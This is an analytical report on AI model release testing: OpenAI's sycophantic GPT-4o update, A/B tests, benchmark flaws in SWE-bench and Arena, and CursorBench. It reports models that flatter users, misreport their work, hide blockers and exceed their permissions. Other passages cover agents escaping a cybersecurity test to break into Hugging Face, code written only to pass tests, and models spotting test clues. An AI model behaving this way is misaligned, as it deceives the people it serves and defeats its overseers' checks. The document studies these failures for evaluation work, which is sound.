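In 2025, failing a safety test could stop a launch at OpenAI, but those tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave. It tested for deception and false statements too, but mainly to track its progress.

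"Vibe check" is OpenAI's informal name for experienced staff talking with a model before release to judge how it feels to use. The testers know the Model Spec well, but they also rely on taste. They will probably miss rare faults. Someone who has 200 conversations with a model has an 18% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000. A few conversations should be enough to notice a common fault, such as flattery in most replies.

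The A/B test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It is also poor at detecting rare harm. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 people on each version, that would be about 7 people per version. If the new version doubled that number to 14, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large almost a fifth of the time.

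An A/B test may also measure the same thing the model was trained to improve, a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't solve. If a developer trains a model to earn thumbs-up and then counts thumbs-up, a good result mostly shows that the training worked. Meta's A/B test had this weakness. Hearts increased, but separate tests showed that the model had become less helpful.

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach, but only if the developer waits long enough at each stage to learn something from it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 and to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). It planned to give its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first.

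### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update contained several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal measured. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

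Changes that seem harmless separately might do this together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal puts a candid answer 0.30 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 towards flattery. Any one change would leave the candid answer 0.18 ahead, but all three would put the flattering answer 0.06 ahead.

The combined model did well in offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems,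 such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one of them asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

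OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, whereas the second post called the reward based on them an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning, but neither post explains this. Commenting on the second post, Willison was surprised that OpenAI hadn't based a reward on the ratings before. He thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automatic evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

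OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let volunteers comment during an "alpha" phase before the launch. The first post had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

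### What employees told reporters

For The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The reporters write that engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that one of these, called HH, did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

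The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH a vibe check. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Perhaps the testers discussed it but left it out of their formal findings. If nobody had named the problem, OpenAI needed better tests. But if the team had named it and lost the argument, a better test would have helped only if its result could stop the launch.

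Hill and Valentino-DeVries also show that the rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. It restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would have understated the problem, since both were too flattering.

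Warnings had come in March, when Altman and other executives received a stream of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no one else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. An update that lasted only a few days can't have caused all of these crises, and it's unclear how many would have happened without ChatGPT. But the cases show why a few days of positive ratings were a poor basis for judging how a model affects people who use it for months.

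### User signals and the "code red" memo

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had relied on users' preferences in developing GPT-4o well before April 2025. People involved in training the model said OpenAI used the results of side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a blog post, reproduces the fullest version of the article.

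According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one of them in LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

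If this is right, the April update added a thumbs-based reward to a system that already favoured answers people liked. That would help explain why earlier updates were sycophantic too. It doesn't prove that LUPO caused the problem, because the sources don't describe a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without LUPO.

The signals were commercially valuable. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. In October 2025, Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

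Altman followed with a "code red" memo on December 1, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delays to other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes his instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Altman said this should achieve, for example, the top spot on LM Arena.

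The memo asked staff to make greater use of the kind of evidence that had misled them in April, but they didn't necessarily repeat the mistake. A user signal that is useful at a small weight can be harmful at a large one, as in the business-plan example. OpenAI told the Journal that it had changed its training to keep such signals from having too much influence, and that it balanced them with expert review and extensive testing. It hasn't published the weights it gives these signals, so outsiders can't check.

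Competition also affected the timing of releases. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its launch that month. The article doesn't say that these employees had found anything unsafe, but OpenAI was under strong pressure to move fast, seven months after promising to listen more closely to its testers. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told a conference organised by Fortune (2025) that the code red was largely about improving the models faster in areas the company had chosen to focus on.

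### When users want the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less "effusively agreeable", and immediately cut off access to the older model. Platformer described a huge backlash from users. Many found GPT-5 cold. One told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone" they had come to see as a friend and companion.

OpenAI relented within days. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage of its older models when deciding how long to offer them. In October he said the company had reduced the serious mental health risks, and it then offered a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

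The protests were good evidence that losing the model hurt people, but not that keeping it would help them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more. Either way, a developer can't assume that its most devoted users benefit most.

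There was also evidence that the replacement was safer. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October. GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Keeping an old model as an option may concentrate the risk among the people who choose it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If 10,000 people in a million chose the old model, including half of those who are attached, the attached users would make up 7.5% of its users, 50 times their share of all users. If the company decides how long to keep the model by looking at usage, their long daily conversations would count as a reason to keep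 it.

Good evidence of serious harm should determine which model people get by default and whether the old one remains available. Users' attachment to the old model is a better guide to how gradually to remove it. A developer can give people notice before removing a model, let existing users keep it for a fixed period while new users get the safer one, and add protections to the old model. OpenAI already sends some conversations with people in distress to what it calls safer models.

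Letting users choose a personality solves part of the problem, because someone who wants a warmer style doesn't need a model that agrees with delusions. But it gives the developer more versions to test, and training for one style can affect the others, as happened with the Nerdy personality.

### How OpenAI decided in 2026

The best evidence that OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour is its decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

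The new model had become less prone to "laziness", a fault ChatGPT's users had complained about in 2023. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

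Shelving the model fits the promise to block launches over deception and unreliability, but OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious by then. In July its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added alignment tests that a version of Astra must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. It also halted work that didn't comply with its new controls. These measures go further than the promises of 2025, but the attack seems to have prompted them.

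Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a section called "Blocker Deception".

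OpenAI held back one model partly because it misreported its work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on a similar measure. This may be reasonable if the second fault is much milder, but the press reports on GPT-6.1 give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell what failure rate OpenAI considers acceptable. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring. thezvi argues that equal scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

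The evidence on OpenAI's other promises is less complete.

| Promise from 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block launches over bad behaviour | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Block them on qualitative evidence, even if the A/B tests look good | The shelving doesn't test this, because formal tests found the faults |
| Test for sycophancy before release | GPT-6 Astra's card has headings for mental health and deception, but none for sycophancy in its chapters on health, false statements and alignment |
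| Offer an opt-in alpha phase in some cases | GPT-6 Astra's early access is not an example, since it began after the decision to launch |
| Explain known limitations | The cards report regressions, and OpenAI has corrected GPT-6 Astra's in public |

OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without giving it a heading, either as part of a broader test or with results it keeps private. But the failure to test for sycophancy was an important part of what went wrong in 2025, so publishing a score for each new model would be an easy way for the company to show that it had kept its promise.

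An alpha phase would also give OpenAI information that early access doesn't, because volunteers could describe faults in their own words and their objections could still persuade it not to launch. But the volunteers would be enthusiasts, and the A/B test had already shown that people who try a flattering model briefly may like it.

OpenAI has also become better at predicting faults. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use tools. Restoring an older model won't recover files that an agent has already deleted.

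### Should testers be able to overrule the numbers?

One argument for letting testers stop a release comes from April 2025, when the A/B test of HH measured users' approval, which HH had been partly trained on. Testers who disliked HH provided different evidence, so their objection deserved more weight than the size of their group would suggest.

This can be put in terms of odds, here the number of bad updates for each good one. New evidence changes them as follows:

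odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the update is bad ÷ chance if it is good)

Suppose that 95% of good updates do well in the A/B test, but so do 90% of flattering ones. Suppose also that testers object to 60% of flattering updates and 15% of good ones, and that their objections don't depend on the A/B result.

| Share of updates that are flattering | Chance that this one is, after a good A/B test | After a good A/B test and an objection |
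|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 49% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% |

The good A/B result hardly changes the odds that the update is flattering, but the objection multiplies them by four. The decision also depends on B, the harm from releasing a flattering update, and C, the harm from delaying a good one. The developer should delay when the chance that the update is flattering exceeds C/(B + C). If B is four times C, the threshold is 20%, so the developer should delay in the first row and release in the second. For a product with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, B could easily be much more than four times the harm from a week's delay.

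The same table contains an argument against giving testers a veto. If flattering updates are rare, most objections will be false alarms, and adding testers can make this worse. Suppose five people test a model, and each has a 10% chance of disliking a good update and a 60% chance of disliking a flattering one. If any one tester can block a release, they will stop 99% of flattering updates but also 41% of good ones. If at least three must object, they will stop 68% of flattering updates and about 1% of good ones. Real testers talk to one another and often share tastes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

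Their tastes may also differ from the public's. Model Behavior had helped make ChatGPT warm and empathetic, and some users later grieved when GPT-5 became less so. A small team that could block an update without giving reasons could impose its preferences on hundreds of millions of people. It could also be wrong without anyone finding out, because the public never uses a blocked update. And engineers can't tell what to change from a remark that a model feels "slightly off."

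An update can make a model worse even if testers report no problems. Informal testing would probably have missed the small loss of quality caused by the instruction that shortened Claude Code's answers.

A better arrangement would let testers delay a release, but require them to describe the fault they noticed and provide conversations that show it. The developer would then have a few days to build a test for that fault. For HH, staff could have written 100 requests for opinions on bad business plans, reckless decisions and false beliefs, then asked people to judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. The judges would have needed to compare HH's answers with the Model Spec as well as with GG's answers, because GG was also too flattering.

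If the test confirmed the objection, the developer would fix the model. If it didn't, a named executive could approve the launch and record why, so that the company could later check whether the testers or the executives were right more often. The executive would still have to use judgement about faults too subtle or too slow to test in a few days, but could release the update to a small share of users first and wait. One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been about 5 million people, which is probably enough to produce the complaints that OpenAI received that weekend.

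## How feedback-driven and benchmark-driven development differ

Developers deciding what to work on can start from what users and staff complain about, or they can choose a benchmark and try to raise the model's score on it, and most do some of both. OpenAI faced a similar choice much later in development, when its staff disagreed about the finished April 2025 update to GPT-4o and the company had to decide which evidence to trust.

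| | Feedback from use | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | Users and staff, through what they do and complain about | Whoever wrote the tasks and the scoring rule |
| How soon the answer comes | Within an hour for a code edit, weeks for return visits, but only after people have used the model | Often within hours, before anyone has used the model, once the tests exist |
| Whether a developer can repeat it | Not exactly, because users, their work and the product keep changing | Yes, apart from some random variation |
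| Whether outsiders can check it | Rarely, because the conversations are private | Yes, if the tasks are public, but then models may train on them |
| Main cost | Customers suffer the failures | Experts' time to write and check tasks, and computation to run them |
| How it can be gamed | Flattering users, saying goodbye, avoiding risky work | Memorising answers, satisfying a test without solving the problem, publishing only the best result |

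Anthropic said it had tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet less for competition problems and more for business use. Competition problems in maths and programming make convenient benchmarks because a program can check the answers. If a company asks a model to tidy up its invoicing software, several different results might be acceptable, and getting better at such work may not raise any published score.

### Faults in two coding benchmarks

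SWE-bench, released in 2023, was designed to test models on real work. Its problems come from bugs that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept the best 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

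OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem. A model could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't part of the problem. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

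These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the total. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

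Some models solved faulty problems, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an option that its description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the option from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized, so we can't tell how much this raised their scores.

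OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Codex agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, separately from the agents, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

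A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but only 482 remain if we exclude the 249 that the engineers considered broken. So at least 105 of the passes must have been on those 249 tasks. For about 69 of them, the engineers' most common label was that the tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault, such as missing instructions or tests that were too strict. The models may have guessed well or remembered the answers, or the engineers may have been too severe.

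OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. But the tasks are public, so anyone can look up OpenAI's examples and decide whether they are unfair, whereas only Cursor can examine the live sessions that produced Composer's A/B results.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

Even a fair test may pass code that people wouldn't want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change.) The maintainers worked on three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 problems. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

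The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' severity or inconsistency. A model with a raw approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

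The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The usual 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. We can estimate its effect from the unadjusted gap of 35 points, which METR also reports. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. In either case, the models would do considerably worse with the maintainers than on the tests.

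The maintainers objected to poor style, to changes that broke other code, and sometimes to patches that didn't fix the reported fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without fixing the fault. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the model sometimes wrote code just to satisfy a test, although METR doesn't identify the cause. If test exploitation is the cause, tuning a model for business use doesn't prevent it.

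METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which made the review easier than a real one. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed.

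METR also found that approval was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank and was no longer significant when METR included only models that had led the benchmark at release.

### What benchmarks can do that feedback can't

Benchmarks can detect much smaller changes than users can. Detecting a drop in success from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 attempts per version if the two versions attempt different tasks. But a developer can give both versions the same benchmark tasks, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If 5% of the tasks change from pass to fail with the new version and 2% change from fail to pass, about 600 tasks are enough. Customers don't usually make the same request to two versions of a model, so live feedback can't match this sensitivity.

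A benchmark can also turn a vague complaint into something an engineer can act on. In spring 2026, Claude Code's users could say only that its answers seemed worse, but Anthropic ran tests and found a line in the system prompt that was partly responsible.

Users' ratings are also of little use for comparing developers' models. People ask ChatGPT and Claude for different things and may have different rating habits, so the model with the lower approval rate could still be the better one. When two companies run the same public benchmark under the same conditions, their scores at least measure performance on the same tasks.

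Waiting for feedback on rare situations is slow and harmful. If a dangerous situation arises in one session in 100,000, a developer would need about 20 million sessions to observe it 200 times, and customers would suffer whenever the model failed. Engineers could write 200 test cases instead. No responsible developer would wait for customers to discover a model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to track some of the abilities covered by its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, so a broken benchmark could also distort a safety decision.

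Feedback is also limited to what people try. A benchmark can include tasks that people expect a model to fail, so it can show when a new model becomes able to do them.

Benchmarks don't help if nobody has written the right test, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Feedback is better for discovering a new kind of fault, and benchmarks are better for measuring it afterwards.

### Public votes as a benchmark

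Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, makes a benchmark out of its visitors' votes between anonymous models. An average of each model's wins would be unfair to models that faced stronger opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports. It gives each model a rating, and the chance that a model rated a beats one rated b is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

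A model rated 100 points above another should beat it 64% of the time. If the second model is rated 100 points above a third, the first should beat the third 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared those two directly. Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes.

Visitors to Arena write the requests and vote on the answers. Their requests change over time, so a model can't memorise a fixed list of answers. But the votes are preferences, and voters may miss errors or favour a confident or friendly style. An early version of GPT-4o that relied heavily on users' preferences did much better on Arena than on OpenAI's internal tests.

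The clearest example of a misleading rating is that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who didn't find the model that good. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for people to examine and added the public version to its site.

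Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March. No academic laboratory tested any in that period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed Arena was showing them too rarely.

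To see what a company could gain by entering several versions of a model, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report the result inconsistently, in one place as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and in another as about 50 points from 20.

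Arena's *Our Response* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It also correctly points out that the identical models' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company benefits from that uncertainty if it can choose the higher of two scores.

How much a company benefits from testing many versions depends on whether they differ in quality or only in luck. Suppose it tests 27 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best score will be about 45 points above the mean. Roughly 36 of those points reflect voters' actual preference for that version, and the other 9 are luck. Collecting new votes after the release would remove the 9 points and leave the 36. Arena similarly estimates that luck adds about 11 points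 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this falls to zero as new votes arrive.

Arena considers the rest of the gain legitimate because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That's reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. But if a company has 27 equally capable versions and releases the one with the most appealing tone, it moves up the ranking without offering a more useful model. In an early reaction to the dispute, Willison also complained that Arena had ignored the effect of hiding the other versions' scores, from which the public could have judged how reliably a company builds good models.

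Singh and colleagues suspected that companies could also use Arena's votes and requests for training. By their estimate, Google's and OpenAI's models had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The experiment does suggest that a model can learn what suits one audience without becoming much better in general.

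Arena has since dealt with some of these problems. Under the September 2025 policy of LMArena, as the site was then called, a rating based on votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found 205 that had quietly stopped appearing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company to confirm in writing that the version tested before release is the one it will release, a rule that addresses what Meta did with Llama 4. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

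The September 2025 policy still let companies test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena also continued to give companies conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

Arena now also ranks agents partly by their behaviour. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes measuring how reliably models use the command line by how often their commands fail. This measure avoids voters' preference for a pleasant style, but a model could raise its score by running many trivial commands, much as Composer learned to ask questions to protect its reward.

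### CursorBench

A developer can also build private tests from real use. Cursor created CursorBench after its staff noticed that public scores no longer matched programmers' opinions of models. Jain gives three reasons for the mismatch. Public benchmarks concentrate on work such as fixing bugs, or on puzzles such as finding the best chess move, but most of Cursor's users ask for other things. The benchmarks also often accept only some of the valid solutions, and models may already have been exposed to the answers.

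CursorBench's short requests leave much for the model to work out. Anthropic's interview with Nate Schmidt, who runs Cursor's evaluations, describes a task in which the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model passes only if it finds the real cause. Because such tasks have many acceptable solutions, Cursor uses agents to grade them. When Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9%, a record at the time, Schmidt's team suspected cheating and read its reasoning on the hardest tasks before accepting the result.

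According to Jain, CursorBench separates the best models more clearly than public benchmarks do, and its rankings are closer to what Cursor sees in live use. Cursor chose both the tasks and the measures of live use, and hasn't published the data behind the comparison, which weakens it as evidence for the approach.

CursorBench may also underrepresent the work that models do worst. If every agent failed at a job and an engineer did it by hand, Cursor Blame would have no request to trace the code back to, so the benchmark would miss that job unless Cursor added it another way.

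Cursor's table for CursorBench 4.1 also reports what each model costs. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% at its highest effort, at an average cost of $48.11 per task, and 53.4% at its lowest, for $4.26. Many customers would accept a score about eight points lower for less than a tenth of the price, but a ranking by score alone would not show that option.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation also tests a new model on real use, by replaying past conversations with it. The prompts are representative of what users ask, so it is harder for the model to distinguish the test from real use.

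A model may behave better in a test than with a customer if it can tell the difference. Artificial prompts often contain clues, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy description of the problem, or an obvious opportunity to cheat. Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are tests, and a certain clue appears in half of the tests but only one in 1,000 real conversations. A conversation containing that clue has an 83% chance of being a test. Training can teach a model to behave differently when the clue is present, even if the model never works out this probability explicitly.

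If the test consists of real conversations instead, the clue appears equally often in tests and in ordinary use. The model then can't use it to recognize a test, and the chance that it is being tested stays at 1%. Other clues can still reveal a replay. The conversation may refer to old news as current, or a simulated tool may return results that a real one wouldn't. If the new model answers differently from the original, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense.

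### How tests from real use age

Tests taken from real use stay realistic only while people keep working the same way. Cursor released CursorBench 4.0 with longer tasks, including investigations and jobs that the agent has to manage over time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on an earlier version, close behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. Composer 2.5 scores 27.7% in Cursor's table for version 4.0. The lower score doesn't show that the model got worse, because the test had become much harder.

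A small revision to a benchmark can change the rankings. For version 4.1, Cursor changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort had led Gemini 4 Argon at high effort by 55.5% to 52.9% on version 4.0, but on 4.1 Argon led by 56.5% to 54.4%. Some of the change may be due to chance. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. Its tables don't give the number of tasks, but if there were 200, each score would have a margin of error of about seven points.

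To measure progress across two versions of a benchmark, a developer has to run some of the same models on both. Cursor did this with several models on versions 4.0 and 4.1 of its benchmark, but Composer 2.5 isn't in the table for 4.1. A developer can also keep a small group of old tasks unchanged, although a model may eventually solve all of them.

Public benchmarks need similar maintenance. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new version of a command-line benchmark, repaired some tasks, removed others that had become too easy, and gave agents eight hours per task. Newer public benchmarks have also borrowed features of real requests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark with detailed criteria for code quality and task descriptions a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. Cognition also sells coding tools, so it has an interest in the results.

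### Why outsiders can't check them

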